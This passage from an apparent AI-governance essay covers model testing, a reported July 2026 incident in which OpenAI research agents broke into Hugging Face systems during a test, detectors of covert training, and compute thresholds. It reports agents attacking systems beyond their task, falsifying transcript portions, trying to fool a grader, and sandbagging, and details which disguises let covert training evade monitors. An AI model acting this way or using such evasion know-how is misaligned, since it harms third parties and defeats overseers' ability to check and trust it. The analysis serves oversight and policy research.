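Supporters of testing can reply that the incident shows their method working. The damage was limited, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In response, the company used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Antivirus analysts learn in much the same way from the first victims of a virus.

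That reply holds only if people can recover from the first failure. In this case, the test that was meant to reveal the danger also caused the failure. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They had so many records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the company's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack rests on its own tests.

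### What a reassuring test result can miss

Testers can examine only the models that someone submits. OpenAI's framework covers every leading model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Governments know less about models that companies use only internally. Fist and colleagues point out that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies. They describe two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports about internal models. These laws would help with companies that obey them, but a developer that secretly breaks a ban will not submit its model for testing.

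A test can also miss an ability the model has. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to get models to perform. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts or reason step by step before answering. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Testing is especially likely to miss dangerous tasks that a model completes only rarely. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, and testers let it try 100 times. The chance that they see no success is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If users later make a million attempts, they can expect about 1,000 successes.

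Testers also need a margin of safety to stay ahead of the next model. Anthropic's first policy called for one large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that a dangerous model would not follow too quickly after one that passed. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. If an important ability appeared suddenly, tests of the previous model might give no warning.

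Finally, a model might deliberately perform significantly worse in a safety test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes in its framework either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. In April 2025 the company still listed sandbagging as a subject for further research.

The Hugging Face agents reasoned at length about how they would be judged, though they did not sandbag because they were trying to get a high score. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents also misunderstood the scoring program and tried to fool a check it did not make. A model can therefore try to influence a test without understanding it well,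 and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes.

### Forbidding particular acts

A regulator could also prohibit certain acts without estimating everything a model can do. Russell would remove from the market any system that violated his basic requirements, such as not breaking into other computers.

The Hugging Face attack would have violated such a rule even if nobody had imagined a message board, because the agents broke into another company's computers. But a rule about behaviour identifies a dangerous system only after it has misbehaved, unless testers can safely provoke the same behaviour. Removal from the market would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

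Russell presents these requirements as necessary but not sufficient. An AI system could speed up AI research fivefold without copying itself or breaking into anything, and OpenAI would still place it at the Critical level.

### From a test result to a monitor

A monitor on a chip cannot measure whether a model is dangerous, even if tests have established that it is. Examiners have to give the monitor a fingerprint of the dangerous model's weights, such as a hash. A computer that checks every weights file before loading it could then refuse any file that matches a fingerprint. This works like an antivirus signature and protects only against copies of a model that someone has already examined.

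Further training changes the hash, even if the new version keeps the dangerous ability. An inspector with access to the weights could look for close matches instead, since a little training usually changes each weight only slightly. However, models with similar weights may behave differently. On 19 July, a research model from the same family as Astra broke into some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI regards the two models as distinct because they had different post-training, the later stages of training that shape much of a model's behaviour. An inspector who matched their weights would learn that they were related, but not whether both were dangerous.

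Even the owner of a model can lose track of its versions. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. They then found another saved version and shut it down on 29 July. An inspector would have to find such versions on other people's computers, and would have no fingerprint for a model that someone had secretly trained from scratch.

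Fingerprints are more useful on an allowlist. A computer that runs only tested weights would reject the secret model and any altered version of a known one, and a proof of which model is running could let outsiders check that the computer follows the list. But developers update their models often, and testing every version thoroughly would be expensive. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for modified versions of a model it has rated below the High level, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. A regulator that adopted the same exemption would have to rely on the developer to notice such an increase.

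## Can a monitor recognise work it was not built on?

A fingerprint cannot reveal a model that someone trained in secret, but the training itself may leave traces that a monitor can recognise. In 2026 three groups of researchers built programs to recognise these traces, and also tested the programs on kinds of work they had not been designed for or had not learned from. If the circularity argument is right and a monitor can recognise only what its makers have already described, these programs should do well on familiar work and badly on everything else.

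### Three detectors of training

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The chips trained an AI model in 867 runs, ran a finished one in 352, and did something unrelated to AI or sat idle in the other 185. A program read nine counters on each chip once a second.

Their classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount, to reach a classification, and the forest combines the results. An algorithm chooses the tests from examples that the researchers have labelled. The forest correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second stretches of readings as training or other work. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised, but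 the classifier had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise.

A monitor cannot reliably identify training from the ratio of calculations to memory traffic alone. Training involves many calculations for each number that the chip fetches from memory, but so does some other work. Rahman and Tajdari used an H100 to test 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them had a ratio in the same range as training. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

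Gargiulo and Kulp measured only the current in the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, training each model in three different ways, and doing 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Another random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors might manage with a much cheaper instrument.

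Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data centre. In half of their simulations, a large training run used 90% of the peak power, and in the other half inference used that share instead. Eight small training jobs ran in the background of every simulation. The new detector searched each five-minute record for a rhythm of roughly one cycle a second. It allowed the rhythm to change speed, because real training speeds up and slows down, for example when one overheated chip delays the rest. A standard test that assumes a fixed rhythm detected 98% of the runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when its speed varied moderately. The new detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of variation, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

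That result depends on how accurate the simulation is. The model of training power came from earlier work that used published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of inference and did not check it against real records. The other two studies used real chips, but only a few. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight at once, all in a single machine, whereas a leading training run connects thousands.

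### Leaving something out

A classifier can get a high score by memorising its examples, so researchers train it on some of their recordings and test it on the rest.

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on how researchers divide the recordings between training and testing. Suppose a chip trains a model for ten minutes and researchers cut the recording into 30-second pieces. If they hold out every fifth piece for testing, the classifier has been trained on the pieces on either side, which look almost the same. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by putting all the pieces of a run in the same set. Gargiulo and Kulp went further and put all the recordings of a language model in the same set, so their 97% is for models that were not in the training set.

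Researchers can also hold out a whole category from the training data, such as every recording from one type of chip. The classifier then has no examples of that category, though the researchers know what it looks like. This test comes close to measuring the circularity directly.

| Left out of the classifier's training | Study | Result on what was left out |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary workload | Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% correct on average |
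| A group of language models | Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct |
| One of nine GPU models | Rahman and Tajdari | Over 99% correct for every GPU |
| Eight of nine GPU models | Rahman and Tajdari | Over 90% correct from one data-centre GPU to another, but often under 50% from a consumer GPU to a data-centre GPU |
| One of 20 families of disguise | Rahman and Tajdari | 92.2% of training detected on average, 42.6% for the worst family |
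| One of four disguises | Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% of training detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |

New models and ordinary workloads caused the classifier little trouble, because developers train nearly all language models in the same way. Training a model that is new to the classifier still involves forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, so it resembles the examples the classifier was built on.

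The results for chips are more mixed. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance, since a regulator would collect examples from many kinds of chip. When they trained their classifier on eight of the nine GPUs, it did almost perfectly on the ninth.

That result is reassuring about today's chips, but it doesn't quite test a new generation. When Rahman and Tajdari left out the B200, the classifier could still learn from two consumer GPUs of the same generation. Each of the other data-centre GPUs also had a closely related chip among the examples. The only chip without one was the laptop GPU, which nobody would use for a dangerous training run. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020. Google, Amazon and Huawei make AI chips with different designs,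 and a regulator would need to collect new recordings from each.

### Disguises that the classifier had not encountered

Disguised training is the hardest of these tests, and the results partly support the circularity argument. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier always detected a disguise once it had examples of it, but without examples its detection rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families. The average without examples was 92.2% over all 20 families, or 95.2% excluding the disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Gargiulo and Kulp give that 20-family average as 98.2%, but 98.2% is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection.

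Gargiulo and Kulp found the same pattern. Their classifier detected 48% to 88% of training under the hardest disguise when it had no examples of that disguise. With examples of the disguise but none from the language model in question, it detected 86% to 100%. They conclude that an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model.

These figures are much better than one might expect from the circularity argument. Most disguises failed against a classifier that had never encountered them. But the average is a poor guide to the results a determined operator would get, because they would test several disguises and choose the one that worked best. For such an operator, the 42.6% in Rahman and Tajdari's study is more relevant than the 92.2%.

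Large training runs may be harder to hide. When Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises that spread the work over several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training, even when it had been built without examples of that disguise. They think the traffic between chips provides additional clues. They conclude that the defender has the advantage, but say more rounds of testing are needed to find out whether someone with access to the classifier could always defeat it.

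A long run also gives inspectors many chances to notice it. Kimpson and colleagues' detector missed up to 73% of the five-minute records under the strongest disguise they tried. But a test that combined the records over a day caught 87% of the runs, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

Monitoring for longer does not always help, because a disguise that evades a detector once may evade it in the same way every time. If the 27% chance had applied independently to each record, almost no run would have lasted a day undetected. But 26 of the 200 simulated runs did. In 25 of these, the evidence was not growing on average, so the test would never have caught them.

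### What the researchers already knew

A classifier's designers still know about a disguise that they hold out of its training data. Rahman and Tajdari worked in five rounds, inventing disguises and then improving the detector. In some rounds they added new measurements because a disguise had defeated the previous version. When they later held out that disguise, they trained the classifier without recordings of it but kept the measurements they had added because of it.

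Gargiulo and Kulp similarly added a second test, which searches a recording for the brief drop in activity during a weight update. This raised detection of the hardest disguise from 48–88% to 98–100%. They set the test's sensitivity using only undisguised recordings, which is good practice, but they designed the test in response to that particular disguise. The improvement therefore shows that they could fix a known weakness, and the original 48–88% is a better guide to how well the detector would handle a disguise nobody had thought of.

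A fairer test uses recordings that someone else made. In his study of a chip's supply current, Kimpson ran this test on the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. He used the same model of GPU, but a slower instrument and a much smaller language model. The classifier built on examples of disguised training recognised all three runs of one kind of disguised training, but it also labelled all of the chip's prompt reading as training. The other, built only on undisguised work, wrongly flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the disguised runs completely.

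The false alarms are surprising because all the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's own collection was prompt reading. Both classifiers had plenty of examples of that work, yet one still failed on another researcher's version of it. The comparison shows that a regulator can't assume an accuracy figure from one laboratory will hold elsewhere. Gargiulo and Kulp's method may still be sound, since some of the difference may come from the instrument. Kimpson points out that an inspector couldn't have told from either classifier which of the two results to expect.

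### What each detector depends on

All the held-out tests so far have varied the model, the chip or the disguise, but not the basic method of training. A dangerous system might be trained by a new method, and a detector could recognise that training only if it shared the feature of present-day training that the detector uses.

Rahman and Tajdari are confident because the backward pass makes training on a given amount of text use about three times as much energy as reading it. They argue that an operator can move this energy use around but can't remove it without giving up some of the training.

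The argument is sound as physics but less useful to a monitor than it seems, because the monitor has no measure of how much text the chip has processed. A chip that trains on one million tokens uses roughly as much energy as one that reads three million with the same model. In the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use, the part that separates training from inference ignores the absolute level of power. It uses changes over time instead, and these depend on how developers currently organise training.

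The energy argument would no longer apply if someone found a way to train leading models without a backward pass, since every step would be a forward pass. One such method could be to make small random changes to the weights and keep those that improved the results. The classifier might still detect something unusual, but nobody has tested this.

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector depends most on the weight update. This is probably the most durable of the three features, because any training method must change the model's weights and write the new values to memory. But the coil detects the update only indirectly, by recording a drop in activity that occurs because today's updates spend more time moving numbers than calculating. A different update rule, or a chip that handles memory differently, could change the size and shape of that drop.

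The regular rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for is the least durable sign of training. If the chips did not have to wait for one another after each step, the data centre's power draw would have no common rhythm. The researchers exclude this kind of training from their main claims, but in one small test they simulated training with a much less regular rhythm. Three classification rules that had each separated ordinary training from inference perfectly detected 47%, 59% and 100% of it.

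This is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing a different training method. The rule that detected everything used the general shape of the power signal, so a detector that doesn't need a steady rhythm may be possible. But one simulated example is weak evidence, and the other two rules had looked equally good until the training method changed.

Reinforcement learning would be a more urgent test, because companies already use it to train their leading models. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and learns from those that succeed. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list it as a kind of training, and the simulation does not include it. The detectors may recognise it, but the published accuracy figures do not show that they do.

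### Measuring how much instead of what kind

A monitor could avoid the problem of unknown methods by estimating only how much work a chip does. Every operation uses energy, whatever the method, so a power meter might reveal work that the operator has not declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how well this would work against an operator who tries to cheat.

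They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared settings. For Nvidia A100 GPUs, the worst case was 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is a cautious upper limit, and hiding that much may not be possible on a real chip, but they also found a case in which at least 41% stayed hidden. A power meter alone therefore gives only a weak limit on hidden computation, because it shows only the total and the energy used by a single operation varies widely.

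If inspectors can also repeat the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the limit on the hidden share is much lower, at 5.9% in the most favourable case. This requires much of the access that compute accounting already needs.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which an inspector sends the chip puzzles that take a known amount of computation or memory and times the answers. If the chip is busy, it answers later than expected. The inspector does not need to trust the chip's counters or firmware. The paper treats the delays as rough signs of use, not proof. A late answer may show that the chip is occupied, but not whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

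### Flagging whatever is unfamiliar

Anomaly detection might answer the circularity argument, because it needs no examples of forbidden work. It could in principle catch a new training method on the first day someone used it, just as Kimpson's detector caught hidden training after learning only from declared work.

An anomaly detector also needs a description of "normal" work. Large computers already use such detectors, mostly to find faults, with mixed results. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) reports one of the better results, from 79 days of records from a working cluster. The records contained 29 real failures, and the researchers deliberately caused another 140 faults. Their system found about 82% of the problems, and about 9% of its alarms were false. It worked partly by checking whether the current job could explain a strange reading, such as a sudden rise in power. An inspector could use the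 same check only if the operator told the truth about its jobs.

Other systems do worse. *eACGM* (2025) tested a method that groups similar GPU readings and treats outliers as faults. The method was right 65% of the time when the researchers made several programs compete for the same GPUs. *Seeing is believing* (2025) notes that no single detector works consistently across all workloads and kinds of anomaly. It adds that a cautious threshold reduces false alarms but can severely delay detection, and that one existing system reports a problem only after the data rate has fallen by half.

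These systems look for faults and inefficiency, which nobody is trying to hide. Hidden training may be easier to find than a subtle fault because it changes a chip's activity so much, or harder because someone has disguised it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor would detect hidden training, but they do show what happens when normal work is varied. A research laboratory runs new code every day, and an anomaly detector can flag a permitted experiment as readily as a forbidden one. Someone then has to investigate, which becomes expensive when there are many chips to watch.

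Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to a chip with a narrow, declared job. Even there it fails if the operator is allowed to do some training, because the recordings of normal work must then include training, and the detector will learn to accept it. When Kimpson added enough ordinary training to his recordings, the detector stopped flagging other training. A dangerous run that used the same method as the permitted ones would then pass as normal, since an unprecedented model can be trained with familiar computations.

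### Training is not danger

None of these detectors can therefore answer the central question behind a ban, and their makers do not claim that they can. Rahman and Tajdari set out to detect whether a GPU is training a model, and enforcing a rule that forbids all undeclared training requires little more than that.

This question is slightly broader than what the detectors measure. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not real training, including a non-AI program that repeated a similar cycle, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Each of their three classification rules labelled at least 97% of every load as training. Another of the five went through all the steps of training but threw away each update, so the model never changed. Its power record was the same as that of real training, so no program that has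 only the record can tell them apart.

The more serious gap is that a system can do harm without doing any training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test, and the models behind them were already trained. A perfect training detector on their chips would have correctly classified the work as inference, which most proposals permit, so it would not have helped stop the attack.

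A detector of training can still support a ban if dangerous models must first go through a long and conspicuous training run, because inspectors would then need to recognise only the run. The task would fall again to the people who watch for large runs, and the detector's value would depend on whether training remains necessary, large and similar to what it is today.

The experiments show that a classifier can recognise the training of a model it had no examples of, so the circularity argument is too strong for new models. It is partly right about new disguises, since some worked well against a classifier that had no examples of them. There is almost no evidence about new training methods, and the recordings cannot be used to test whether a classifier recognises danger itself, because they contain no label for it.

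### What a blind trial could show

The best way to reduce this uncertainty would be a blind trial, in which the people who build the detector do not know what work it will be tested on. They would hand over the program and could not change it afterwards. A separate team would then choose the work, including training methods unknown to the detector's makers, and run it on real clusters. A referee would compare the detector's results with what the chips had done.

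A trial of this kind should include reinforcement learning, training spread over many machines, and chips from several manufacturers. It also needs a wide range of permitted work, because a detector that recognised every new training method would be of little use if it also flagged most of that work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their collection leaves out common data-centre uses, such as serving many users at once and processing large amounts of data.

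In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs from a working cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and invited others to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each job involved. The organisers' best program was right about 93% of the time, but competitors received labelled examples of all 26 kinds. A similar trial for AI monitoring would have to keep some categories secret until the end, to test whether monitors can recognise work they were not built on.

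Some of this can already be done. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment. Regulators could also start a cheap test now by keeping an unchanged copy of today's detectors and trying it each year on the newest chips and models. This would test the detectors on methods their designers could not have planned for.

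Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt. Suppose the secret team uses 20 new training methods and the detector recognises all of them. A detector that misses 14% of new methods would still recognise all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the trial can only rule out miss rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 methods, and it is doubtful that anyone could invent that many that were really different.

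The calculation also assumes that the methods in the trial are a fair sample of those developers will use later, but no one can sample methods that do not exist yet. A blind trial can show how well a detector handles methods that today's researchers invent, which is useful because they are the people most likely to find the next one. Regulators would know not to rely on a detector that failed, and they would have a reason to use one that succeeded for the time being, repeating the trial whenever developers changed how they train models.

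## Does the amount of computation keep tracking danger?

Even a monitor that recognised every training run would need a rule for which runs to stop. One such rule is a compute threshold, which treats any model trained with less computation as acceptable. This works only as long as dangerous abilities need more computation than the threshold allows. More computation produces more capable models when developers use similar methods, but methods improve, so the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling.

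### How well size predicts ability

Researchers score a language model's predictions by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and his co-authors start from a formula that other researchers had fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to measured results. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow, so the loss falls smoothly when a developer uses more computation to train a larger model or to train on more text.

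A lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability, but test scores have followed a similar pattern. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, so they probably differed much more in size than in method. The blogger tmychow used them in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* to estimate how scores rise with computation, then predicted how GPT-4.5 should compare with GPT-4, which had about a tenth as much pre-training. (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This is an informal check on one pair of models, but it agrees with the formula.

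### Three estimates of how fast the requirement falls

A yearly efficiency gain of 3x means that, a year from now, developers will need a third as much computation to train an equally capable model. Ho and his co-authors estimated the gain by assuming that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had read more text:

effective N = N × e^(a × years)
effective D = D × e^(b × years)

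Reaching the same loss takes the same effective number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), but better algorithms let the real N shrink by a factor of e^a each year and the real D by a factor of e^b. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the number of operations needed falls by a factor of e^(a + b) a year. For language models from 2012 to 2023, this factor was about 3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability. It measures how much capability rises with computation within a family of similar models, and attributes the remaining improvement in later models to better methods. By this estimate, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year, though the estimate ranges from 2 to 50 depending on the model family used.

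In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an ability that someone else has already reached. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling amounts. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. The results for single scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, so a few unusual models can have a large effect.

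The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure covers only pre-training, while the others include some of the gains from later stages. Catching up can also be faster than making progress at the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT for about 3% of the training computation. That 3% leaves out the computation used to train BERT itself, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher deliberately included them.

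The data are also poor. Scher concludes that Grok 3 used far more computation than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week later and reached the same level. A tenfold improvement in methods during that week does not explain the difference. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. Companies may also train newer models to do well on the tests, which would exaggerate the gain. The 3x estimate assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

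The agreement among some of the lower estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, all roughly 3x to 4x. But one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another is based on the price of running models instead of the computation used to train them. Epoch AI's essay gives an estimate of about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

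### A threshold after two years

Suppose that some dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. If the yearly gain is g, then after t years it will need:

10²⁶ / g^t

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California and New York, would miss this ability within weeks or months at any of these rates. After two years, the threshold would be nine times too high at 3x a year and 3,600 times too high at 60x a year.

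The calculation assumes that the gain stays constant and is the same for a dangerous ability as for ordinary test scores. The faster rates also assume that somebody has already built a model with the ability, since Scher measured how quickly others catch up. If a ban had prevented the first such model, nobody could distil it. The 60x row is therefore more relevant to how a dangerous ability might spread after one developer has reached it than to when the first developer could reach it. Even without that first model, developers can use existing models to help produce training data for more capable ones.

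The gain may also depend on how large training runs are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computation may explain most of the measured progress, more than the discovery of new methods does. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When the results are extrapolated to the largest runs, the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on account for 88% of the total gain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

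If this is right, a cap on training would also slow the gains that make the cap outdated. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion is about runs a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI thinks better training data also account for much of the progress, partly because models recently improved without much growth in training computation. A cap would do less to slow gains from better data.

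### More ability from the last stage of training

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages of training. In 2024 they found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With these methods, a model could perform as well as one with roughly ten times as much pre-training.

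In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the size of a training run was a poor guide to which model was most capable. Most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training computation, while the amount used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding. A threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

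The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5, because its projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the training run's computation, and further growth would then make the whole run larger. But a single such saving can keep a model below a threshold it would otherwise have crossed.

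### Danger from models that are already trained

A reasoning model often does better if it can work on a problem for longer. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a million tokens while solving one problem. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of the computation in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. None of this computation is included in a training threshold, and it would hardly be noticeable among a data centre's other work.

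Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that this danger would be limited if a model needed a very large amount of inference to become dangerous, because only big clusters could provide it, and inspectors might already be monitoring those. Scher is less hopeful that cost will be a barrier, and cites research in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each, which people who want to cause harm could easily afford.

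Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a few GPUs in one cluster can then run it. A monitor that looks for training would detect nothing forbidden when a model is only being run, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Deleting the model would not fully solve the problem either, because no state could prove to its rivals that it had kept no copies.

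Barnett is most concerned about models that can do AI research. Such a model might be harmless in other respects, but could find training methods that bring a dangerous successor below the threshold. The successor might then do the same, more quickly. In the mathematical model that researchers usually use, this feedback accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles training efficiency. Estimates differ on whether it does. Epoch AI's essay rates a runaway acceleration as less likely than not, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. After such an improvement, the ability in the example would need only 10²¹ FLOP.

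The need for computing power may slow this process. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. AI systems doing research would presumably need experiments too, and a monitor could detect some of those as training. The reasoning behind the experiments would be much harder to recognise, because a model uses the same kind of computation to design a training method as to write a letter.

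### Can a threshold keep up?

A regulator can set the threshold far below the point where it expects danger. If the threshold is lower by a factor m, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the margin lasts log m / log g years. The last column of the table shows how long a hundredfold margin lasts. Each further factor of ten adds about two years if efficiency improves 3x a year, but only about seven months at 60x, and it makes additional harmless models illegal. This is a good way to gain time at the slower rates, but nobody knows what amount of computation the margin should be measured from.

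Regulators could also revise the threshold over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This would work well if efficiency improved in small steps and developers reported their results honestly. But regulators would see the evidence only after someone had trained the more efficient model, too late for a new threshold to prevent that training. A single invention can also bring a large gain. Ho and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate.

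With a fixed schedule, regulators wouldn't have to wait for evidence, but they would have to predict how fast efficiency improves. If they cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year and efficiency improved 6x a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If efficiency improved 60x a year, it would be 400 times too high.

Counting all the computation behind a model would correct some of the errors. GPT-5's total would include the experiments that made it possible, and a distilled model's total would include the training of its larger teacher. However, regulators would have to decide where to stop counting. If they included the training of every model whose outputs a developer had used, a student who fine-tuned a small model on text from a leading chatbot could exceed the limit. A fuller count also would not solve the main problem, because better methods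 reduce the total as well.

The remaining option is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. A cap on computing would slow this research somewhat, because researchers need computation to test new methods (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). But it would not stop people from publishing ideas or trying them on small models, and some of those ideas might also work on large ones.

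### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team combines most of these measures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty sets numerical limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

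| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and the relevant limit | Requires advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Permitted without approval |

Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could demand copies of the model during training and pause the run. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

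The treaty covers chips based on what they can do, whatever their makers call them. Any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors would have continuous access to check what the chips were doing, and could have them switched off if no way of checking was good enough. Governments would also track new chips from the factory. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring could not break the main limit quickly.

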